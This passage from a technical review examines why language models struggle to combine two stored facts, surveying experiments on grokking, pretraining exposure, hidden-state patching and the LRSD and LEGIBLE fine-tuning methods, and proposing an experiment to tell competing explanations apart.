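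The networks therefore seem to face two obstacles, and the handoff explanation covers both. An ordinary network needs a copy of the second fact in its upper layers. A looped network doesn't need that copy, but the result of its first loop still has to resemble an ordinary input.

A looped network also has trouble using facts it learns later. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with shared weights until it could combine isolated facts, then taught it 2,000 new facts by fine-tuning. It could immediately use a new fact as the first hop. When the new fact was the second hop, it found the right bridge entity but failed to give the answer. To answer correctly, it needed either another long period of training or many two-hop examples containing the new facts. So a looped design may not remove the need to train on the consequences of a new fact when updating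 a model.

The same experiments show that grokking isn't always a sign of composition. In one version, the training data included extra examples with the isolated facts in second position only. The network's accuracy on new chains rose late in training, as in ordinary grokking, but the network wasn't finding the bridge entity before producing its answers. When it later learned new facts, it couldn't combine them with old ones.

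### Composed sentences in pretraining

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* tests whether similar limits apply to facts in English sentences. The experimenters invented 100,000 people and gave each one six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, as well as a friend and an enemy from the same group. They trained GPT-2 Small, a network with 124 million parameters, from scratch on five versions of each person's biography.

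They divided the people into two halves of 50,000, keeping each person's friend and enemy in the same half as that person. The pretraining text contained only biographies for the unexposed half, but for the exposed half it could also include composed sentences such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." They then fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the exposed people and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed half.

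Without any composed sentences in pretraining, the model answered 97% of single-fact questions but only 1% of two-hop questions. Versions with 354 and 774 million parameters also scored about 1% on the unexposed half. With the most effective mix of composed text, the model answered 76% of two-hop questions about the exposed people it was tested on, but still only 1% about unexposed people. A Llama-style network of the same size gave similar results.

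The 1% result is strong evidence that the model couldn't combine facts about unexposed people. It had forgotten some single facts about them because the composed text took up most of its training, but it still recalled 82%. When it recalled both of the facts that a two-hop question needed, it never answered the question correctly.

The 76% is much weaker evidence of composition. The composed sentences apparently covered the whole exposed half, including the people in the test, so the model had probably read many of the answers in pretraining. Every two-hop question goes through a friend or an enemy, but in this condition the model could name the right one only 60% of the time, so it is hard to see how it could answer 76% of the questions by finding that person first. The paper concludes that the extra text seems to teach associations about particular people, not a reusable way of combining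 facts. Accuracy on three-hop questions supports this, since it never rose above about 2%.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the composed sentences. Sentences that left out the friend's name raised it to 54%, or to 71% when the experimenters wrote them as database entries. Sentences that included the name, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", left it at 2%, even though they contain the same answer. When the name is there, the model can learn to predict Ashford from "Delia Crane" without using the connection to Marcus.

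Real pretraining text is less tidy than this. A long article may discuss a person, their spouse and the spouse's career on the same page, and the paper leaves open whether such passages could have the same effect as composed sentences. If they can, a large pretrained model would combine well-documented facts much better than obscure ones. Longer chains also require more training data. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found that starting with short chains and gradually adding longer ones reduces the exponential growth in the data a network needs, but doesn't eliminate it.

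### A task on which the weights beat the prompt

In most of the tests so far, models did better with facts in the prompt than in their weights. But Wang and colleagues found a task on which a small transformer with the facts in its weights did far better than two leading models of early 2024 with the facts in their prompts.

The task extends their comparison test. For some entities, the training data omits the value of an attribute, such as a person's age, and only includes comparisons with entities whose values are given. Each question is about how two of the entities with missing values compare. Suppose the facts are that Ana is younger than Ben, Ben is 30, Cal is 45 and Eve is older than Cal. To work out that Ana is younger than Eve, a model has to find Ben and Cal among all the people it could have used. Each entity in a question appears in more than 50 facts, and each useful intermediate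 entity appears in more than 900.

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro the facts as English sentences in random order. In one version, the prompt contained all the facts about the attribute in question. In the other, it contained only the facts within two steps of the two entities, which were enough to find the answer. There were three possible answers, so guessing would score 33.3%. The results were:

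| Model and facts | Immediate answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 28,000 facts in the prompt | 28.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 5,400 facts in the prompt | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, about 5,400 facts in the prompt | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Small transformer, facts in its weights | 99.3% | – |

The percentages suggest that the test had about 150 questions, so even the 37.3% could come from lucky guessing. Gemini did worse with written reasoning because it often concluded that the question couldn't be answered, which Wang and colleagues counted as wrong. With the full list of facts, this happened in 70.7% of cases. Most of the written arguments that reached the right answer contained invented facts or errors in logic.

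The small transformer had a large advantage because it did the search during training. Its training data contained 563,000 facts, with about 54 comparisons for each unstated value, which is usually enough to work out which of the 20 possible values an entity has. Wang and colleagues found that the network had inferred and stored most of these values, although it was never trained to state them directly. To answer a question, it only had to retrieve two stored values and compare them, as in the simpler comparison task.

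Gemini and GPT-4-Turbo had no special training on this task and had to do the whole search after reading the prompt. A fairer comparison would also train a transformer on many such prompts, each with new facts, and then test it on a new one. Guo and colleagues' small network learned to follow chains in its prompt through this kind of training, though its prompts were far shorter.

The 99.3% result shows that long training can turn a hard search into an easy lookup, not that models combine two stored facts better than two written ones. Lampinen and colleagues did something similar by having a model write out the consequences of its documents before fine-tuning, but here the network inferred the missing values by itself. In both cases, the results must be worked out again when the facts change.

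Working out unstated facts also seems to take many more parameters than memorizing stated ones. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) trained networks to predict missing links in a graph of facts, and estimated that they could handle at most about 0.008 bits of "graph search information" per parameter. That is far less than the 2 bits per parameter for memorized facts, although the two figures measure different things.

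A year after Wang and colleagues' test, *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) found a similar result on a related task. A network with special memory layers learned the facts behind large arithmetic problems and then solved the problems from its weights. It did better than o3-mini (at high reasoning effort) and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both had the facts in their prompts in random order and could reason at length. The gap widened as the problems got larger.

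Those models are now well behind the best available, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do with facts in the prompt. The ten-hop lookups on which GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly don't test this directly either, because following a marked chain requires no such search. Running Wang and colleagues' task on Astra, once with an immediate answer and once with written reasoning, would show how much of the gap has closed.

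## Interventions on the hidden state of the bridge entity

Researchers could choose the training data of the small networks, but they can't do so for a large pretrained model. To find out why such a model fails to combine two stored facts, they change one of its hidden states while it processes a question and see whether the answer changes. This work has produced three explanations. The bridge entity may appear in the wrong layer, it may appear in a form that the second lookup can't use, or the later layers may not hold the second fact.

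### A weaker second lookup

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two lookups separately in three LLaMA 2 models. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first lookup, they applied the logit lens at the end of the song's title and recorded how likely the model was to produce "Stevie", the start of the bridge entity's name, at that point. They compared this with a prompt about "Thriller", which Stevie Wonder didn't sing. At the best layer, "Stevie" was more likely with the right song in 71% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% for the 70-billion one, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

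For the second lookup, the researchers shifted the hidden state slightly in the direction that made "Stevie" more likely. If the model uses the bridge entity, its prediction should then move closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did so in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, compared with 50% by chance. Both tests succeeded together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Larger models were therefore better at the first lookup but no better at the second, and the researchers suggest that this may be why the compositionality gap doesn't shrink as models grow.

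These tests count even a small movement in the right direction as a success, and they rely on a lens that often misses the bridge entity, so they are better for comparing the two lookups than for estimating how often a model combines facts. Success rates also vary widely by type of question, which the averages don't show. On questions about the president of the country with a certain national anthem, the second test succeeded in 82 to 89% of cases. Countries were also the easiest bridges in the later test of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

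### Copying a state back to an earlier layer

The second lookup could fail because it starts too late. Biran and colleagues, who had found that the bridge entity appears in earlier layers than the answer, tested this with a procedure they call back-patching. They ran a model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and saved one token's hidden state at a later layer. They then ran the same prompt again and replaced that token's state at an earlier layer with the saved one. This let the model use the layers in between a second time, with no information from outside.

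The experiment used 202 to 595 questions per model, all of which the model had answered wrongly although it knew both facts. Copying the state at "Imagine" corrected 32% of the answers in LLaMA 2 13B and 66% in Pythia 6.9B, with the other four models in between. Copying the state at the last token of the prompt corrected 36 to 62%.

However, Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has about 500 such pairs, and one with 80 layers has more than 3,000, so some of the repairs may be luck. Since nobody knows in advance which pair will work, they don't offer back-patching as a practical method, and they expect chain of thought to work far better.

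The results for the last token also complicate the idea that the model finds the bridge entity too late. In the LLaMA models, copying the last token's hidden state worked slightly more often than copying the one at "Imagine". Biran and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures happen after the model has found the bridge entity. Back-patching gives the model more layers to finish the computation, so it can repair a slow second lookup as well as a slow first one.

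### Newly taught facts in the wrong layers

In July 2026, Dai and colleagues applied a similar method to facts they had just taught by fine-tuning. The facts came from a biomedical database and an academic one. For example, one training question asks which gene is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3), and another asks which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). The test question asks which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. Before training, six Qwen and LLaMA models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered at most 6% of the single-fact questions correctly.

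After fine-tuning on 1,000 facts at once, the models recalled 97 to 99.8% of them but answered only 5 to 18% of the chained questions. When the researchers taught a model only the facts behind one question, accuracy on the chained questions rose to about 30%, or about 60% for Qwen models with all weights trained.

Their method, self-patching, copies the hidden state at the name of the first item, here "embryo", from one layer into another layer of the same model on the same question. The researchers tried every pair of layers, copying in both directions. With the best pair for each question, accuracy on chains rose to between 18% and 54%, or 2.2 to 6.2 times the original accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B went from 12.4% to 50.4% on the biomedical facts, compared with 39.0% when it could write out its reasoning.

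As in Biran and colleagues' experiment, the researchers picked the best pair of layers after seeing which ones gave the right answer. Their main control, inserting the state from an unrelated question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy only to 19.4%. But the control copied states only into the same layer, so it had 28 attempts per question in this model, while self-patching had 784. A comparison of positions is more convincing. In about 500 runs where Qwen2.5-7B had learned the facts but failed to combine them, copying the state at the first item's name recovered 64% of the answers, compared with 14% at a random token and 20% at the words for either relation.

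Dai and colleagues also repeated the scan during training. Before the model had memorized the facts, copying hardly ever helped. Around the time it memorized them, copying between some pairs of layers began to produce the right answer, though the model still failed without it. At that point, some pair already worked in 73% of the LLaMA runs and 63% of the Qwen runs that eventually succeeded without patching. The set of working pairs grew as training continued. In successful runs, it eventually included pairs whose source and target are the same layer, which is equivalent to no patching. In the other runs, it stopped growing before that.

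According to the knowledge–circuit misalignment hypothesis, fine-tuning puts new information in layers from which the model can state the fact, but the information often doesn't reach the middle layers, where the model combines facts. Training stops helping once the model answers the training questions correctly, because little error remains to change the weights.

The states that worked best came from both early and late layers, and both kinds worked best when copied into the middle layers. Dai and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that the only problem is information arriving too late, since copying an early state into a middle layer shouldn't help in that case. They don't test the possibility that fine-tuning makes the layers in between add something unhelpful, which the early state would then overwrite.

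### Training one layer to match another

Dai and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD). It adds a term to the usual training loss:

total loss = answer loss + λ × ‖m − s‖² / ‖s‖²

Here m is the hidden state at the first item's name halfway through the layers, and s is the state at the same position three quarters of the way through. The method treats s as a fixed target, so this term changes only the layers up to the middle one. Training uses only single-fact questions, and the finished model needs no patching.

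With λ = 1, LRSD raised accuracy on chains from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 8.5% to 16.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The two LLaMA models improved by about a fifth. Memorization stayed almost the same. The gains are consistent across three random seeds. However, self-patching, the oracle, had reached 54% in Qwen2.5-3B, which suggests that LRSD recovers only a small part of the possible improvement.

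LRSD also did badly when *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* compared editing methods on Qwen2.5-7B. It got 23% of bridge questions right, compared with 30% for plain fine-tuning, and damaged more of the model's other knowledge. That test changes one fact about a real entity and leaves the second fact alone, whereas Dai and colleagues taught both facts. LRSD could help with one task and not the other, but the result makes it less likely that copying late states into the middle is a general remedy.

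### What the second lookup needs to find

Zhiyun Shi's *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* tests which state the second lookup needs and when. Shi took the hidden state at a name in a neutral sentence, such as "Japan" in "This is about Japan", and inserted it at the end of a phrase such as "the skater's country of citizenship" in a question about that country's head of state. This gives the model the state it would have if it had just read the name, and the experiment can be repeated at every layer.

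On Qwen2.5-7B, inserting the bridge entity's hidden state anywhere in layers 2 to 10 raised accuracy from 6% to about 20%. Writing the country's name in the question raised it only to 34%, because Shi hadn't checked whether the model knew the second facts. Inserting the state in late layers had little effect, so the second lookup must begin earlier. The lookup also continues until late in the model. When Shi blocked later positions from attending to the phrase from layer 24 of 28 onward, 99% of correct answers stayed correct, but only 86% did when the block began at layer 22.

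He then looked at the same phrase after fine-tuning had changed the skater's citizenship. At layer 24, the hidden state was closer to the model's reading of the new country than to its reading of the old one in only 38% of questions. The figure was 23% before the edit, when the model had no reason to think of the new country, so the measure is noisy. Even so, plain fine-tuning had barely moved the state that the second lookup depends on, which usually still resembled the model's reading of Russia.

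Replacing the bridge entity's hidden state with the model's representation of the new country raised accuracy from 21–28% to about 55% across several fine-tuning methods, including CaKE. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. In the unedited model, the same replacement with the original country gave 68%, compared with 51% when the model had to find the country itself. So the second lookup mostly survives fine-tuning, although the gap between 55% and 68% may reflect some damage to it.

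### LEGIBLE

Shi's training method, LEGIBLE, gives the bridge phrase the state that worked in these experiments:

total loss = sentence loss + 3 × (read loss + keep loss)

read loss = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

The sentence loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact and six rewordings of it. In the read loss, h is the edited model's hidden state at the end of the bridge phrase, and e is the original model's state at "Japan" in "This is about Japan", at the same layer. The keep loss uses the same kind of distance to penalize any change in the state at the end of three other people's phrases, so that the model doesn't start treating everyone as a citizen of Japan. The edited model writes the phrases itself, and training includes no two-hop questions.

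In Qwen2.5-7B, training the state at layer 24, where the second lookup has almost finished using it, worked better than training it at layer 10. The state trained at layer 10 drifted away again in the later layers.

Shi tested the method on 213 bridge questions from MQuAKE, whose answer is an old fact about the newly taught item. With immediate answers, accuracy was:

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | Unedited model, original facts | LEGIBLE |
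|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 54% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 52% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38% | 61% | 78% |

The models combined a fact written by LEGIBLE with an old one more often than they combined two facts from pretraining. The scoring is lenient because it accepts the right name anywhere in the first few words and in either of two wordings. Stricter scoring lowered the figures for Qwen2.5-7B to 15%, 35% and 50%, in the same order. In 31 of the 213 questions, the answer also appeared in the training sentences. Without those questions, the figures were 21%, 53% and 66%.

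The gain over the unedited model is surprising, because the new fact replaced one that pretraining had probably repeated many times. Shi argues that pretraining also stores many facts in a form better suited to saying the answer than to using it. He tested this by rewriting facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew, without changing their content. On questions whose second relation hadn't appeared in the rewriting, accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. But after he rewrote 120 facts of one relation, the model did no better on other facts of that relation, so LEGIBLE makes the rewritten facts usable without teaching the model a general skill.

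Shi also ran a comparison that changed only the target e. Training the phrase to match the direction that makes the model say "Japan" gave 22 to 23% across the three smaller models, and matching the vector that represents the word in the model's input gave 25 to 27%. Balesni and colleagues had trained the bridge state toward similar targets without success. On their own semi-synthetic questions, Llama 3 8B scored 17% after fine-tuning, at most 22% with their added losses, and 49% with LEGIBLE. Naming the real entity in the question gave 67%, the most one could expect. The model answered 8% correctly before learning any of the invented facts, so about half of the 17% may be guessing.

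All of these tests use real bridge entities, and the model learned the second facts in pretraining. The tests therefore can't show whether LEGIBLE would let a model combine two invented facts, the case where Balesni and colleagues found scores at chance.

### Two steps or a shortcut

A related repair works in small networks, but it may produce a shortcut. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained a GPT-2-style network on facts such as "Ana's boss is Ben" and "Ben's friend is Cal", with no two-hop questions. They then replaced "Ben" in a question about Ben's friend with the hidden state the network formed for Ana's boss. The network never answered "Cal", which fits Balesni and colleagues' hypothesis that a name learned as an output doesn't work as an input.

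Their remedy was to add examples that map each bridge name to itself, such as "Ben" to "Ben". With one type of first fact, several kinds of transformer then answered new two-hop questions almost perfectly, although accuracy fell as the researchers added more types of first fact. When they supplied these examples for only some of the bridge entities, accuracy roughly matched the share of entities included. They argue that ordinary pretraining does something similar, because real text constantly copies and restates names.

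*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a version of this result for a simplified network. Without the copying examples, the network can learn every individual fact and still fail all two-hop questions, while with them it can answer them all correctly. The proof assumes that training contains no two-hop questions, so it doesn't apply to the networks that learned to combine facts from two-hop examples.

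However, the working network may not be doing two lookups. Lin and colleagues analyzed a one-layer model in which "Ben" has to predict both Ben and his friend Cal, and "Ana" has to predict Ben. Training favors weights that reuse the same pattern, so "Ana" acquires Ben's whole pattern, including the link to Cal, and the model can go straight from Ana to Cal. The model never saw Ana and Cal together in training, so a search of the training data for shortcuts would miss this link. A standard GPT-2 network gave similar outputs, which suggests it found the same solution.

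In large models, both kinds of route can contribute to one answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They built a copy of the model that is easier to interpret, in which 30 million features replace the MLP neurons. A feature is a unit that often responds to one recognizable concept, such as Texas. They used this copy to draw an attribution graph, which traces how features affect one another on a single prompt.

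In the graph, the features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The researchers changed the features in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and made the model name other state capitals. Replacing the features for Texas with those for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland, made it answer "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin couldn't have produced that answer, so the model used the bridge entity.

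This result comes from one carefully chosen prompt. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the graph simplifies what the model does. The result shows that a two-step route and a shortcut can coexist, but not how common this is or how much each contributes.

Shi's attention experiment suggests that models may often answer without depending on the bridge phrase's position. When he blocked access to the phrase from the early layers on, his three models lost only 40 to 48% of their correct answers. The other answers didn't depend on that position, perhaps because the models used shortcuts or because the information reached the answer through other words.

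In longer chains, the answer can appear in an earlier layer than the bridge entity. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used Patchscopes on MQuAKE questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. At two hops, they found the order that Biran and colleagues had reported. At four hops in Llama 3, they could read the final answer at the end of the prompt from layer 4.2 on average. They could read the first bridge entity at the first item's name from layer 5.6. They think the model recalls likely answers from the wording of the question and selects among them later.

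An early answer could also be a lucky guess, since the answer to a question about a language is often "English". But Liu and colleagues also disturbed the early states at the end of the prompt, and in GPT-J this changed the answer more than disturbing the first item's name did. In Llama 3, the stronger model, it had much less effect. So a model's answer can depend partly on an early guess, and patching the bridge entity would then explain only part of that answer.

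### Comparing the three explanations

Each explanation has good evidence from at least one kind of model, and each leaves something out:

| Explanation | Main evidence | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge appears in the wrong layer | Copying a model's own states between layers repairs many failures | Copying early states forward also helps |
| The bridge has the wrong form | Inserting the state from reading the name restores most answers | Small networks can form a usable bridge and still fail |
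| Later layers lack the second fact | Teaching those layers the fact repairs small networks | Models fail on well-known second facts until someone rewrites the first |

Zhang and colleagues showed that a consistent representation of the bridge entity isn't enough to answer a two-hop question. In their small network, they replaced the bridge state in one question with the state that a different fact had produced for the same entity. This worked more often as the network's accuracy on new chains rose, so the network had learned a consistent representation of each entity. The network still failed when its upper layers hadn't stored the second fact.

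A usable bridge state doesn't have to resemble the state for the written name. In the same network, the similarity between the bridge state and the early state for the name was about zero, on a scale where 1 means identical, yet the network almost perfectly combined facts that had appeared in two-hop examples. The bridge state only has to suit the layers that use it, as the state from reading the name apparently does in Shi's models.

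Most of these results could arise because the second lookup works mainly for entities that served as bridges in pretraining. Similarly, the small networks could use a fact as the second step of a chain only after training had used it in that position.

This would explain why semi-synthetic chains succeed more often than chains of two invented facts. It also fits the high scores for countries and low scores for years, because ordinary text often refers to a country indirectly but rarely identifies a year by who was born in it.

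A familiar bridge entity isn't enough if the first lookup doesn't produce a hidden state that the later layers can use. Plain fine-tuning gets about 30% on bridge questions whose bridges are well-known countries, and inserting a different state roughly doubles that. Results improve even for facts from pretraining when Shi rewrites them.

Dai and colleagues' results also count against a strict version. Their second facts were new, so no text in pretraining could have taught the later layers to use them, yet moving a hidden state recovered up to half of the answers. Their bridge entities were real, and scores without patching were lower for the academic facts than for the biomedical ones, perhaps because many of the academic facts probably concern more obscure names. This only weakly supports familiarity, because the two sets differ in many other ways.

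A looser explanation seems more likely to me than any single one. Pretraining may teach a model's later layers to look up facts about familiar entities from a particular kind of hidden state, and a new first fact may have to produce that state early enough for those layers to use it.

That version allows all three failures, since the state can appear too late, have the wrong form, or reach layers that never learned the second fact.

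### An experiment that would separate them

The existing experiments are hard to compare because they differ in two ways. Dai and colleagues moved a model's own states and used new second facts, while Shi inserted states produced by reading a name and used old second facts. An experimenter could try both interventions on the same questions.

The invented facts about Nadia and Scala's heron mascot would suit this test. A question about who created Nadia's favorite language needs an old second fact, and one about the language's mascot needs a new one. For each question the model fails, the experimenter tries two repairs at the end of the phrase "Nadia's favorite programming language". One copies the model's own state from there into an early layer. The other inserts the state from reading "Scala", at the layer where the model normally forms the bridge entity. The explanations predict different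 results:

| Explanation | Own state, copied to an early layer | State from reading "Scala", at the usual layer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong layer | Repairs both questions | Repairs neither |
| Wrong form | Repairs neither | Repairs both questions |
| Later layers lack the second fact | Repairs the mascot question | Repairs neither, since they lack only the mascot |

In the last case, the model should already answer the question about Scala's creator, because its later layers stored that fact during pretraining. If it fails that question too, something must also be wrong with the bridge state. Replacing Scala with an invented language would show whether familiarity matters. If the model does better on the mascot question for Scala than for the invented language, even when it recalls both mascots equally well, then it learned something about using Scala as a bridge from pretraining that it did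 not learn about the invented language from a few fine-tuning documents.

The experimenter should choose the layers on a separate set of questions and keep them fixed, so that no layer is selected because it gives the right answer on a test question. They should also patch in states from unrelated entities, with the same number of attempts, to measure how often a patch produces the right answer by chance.
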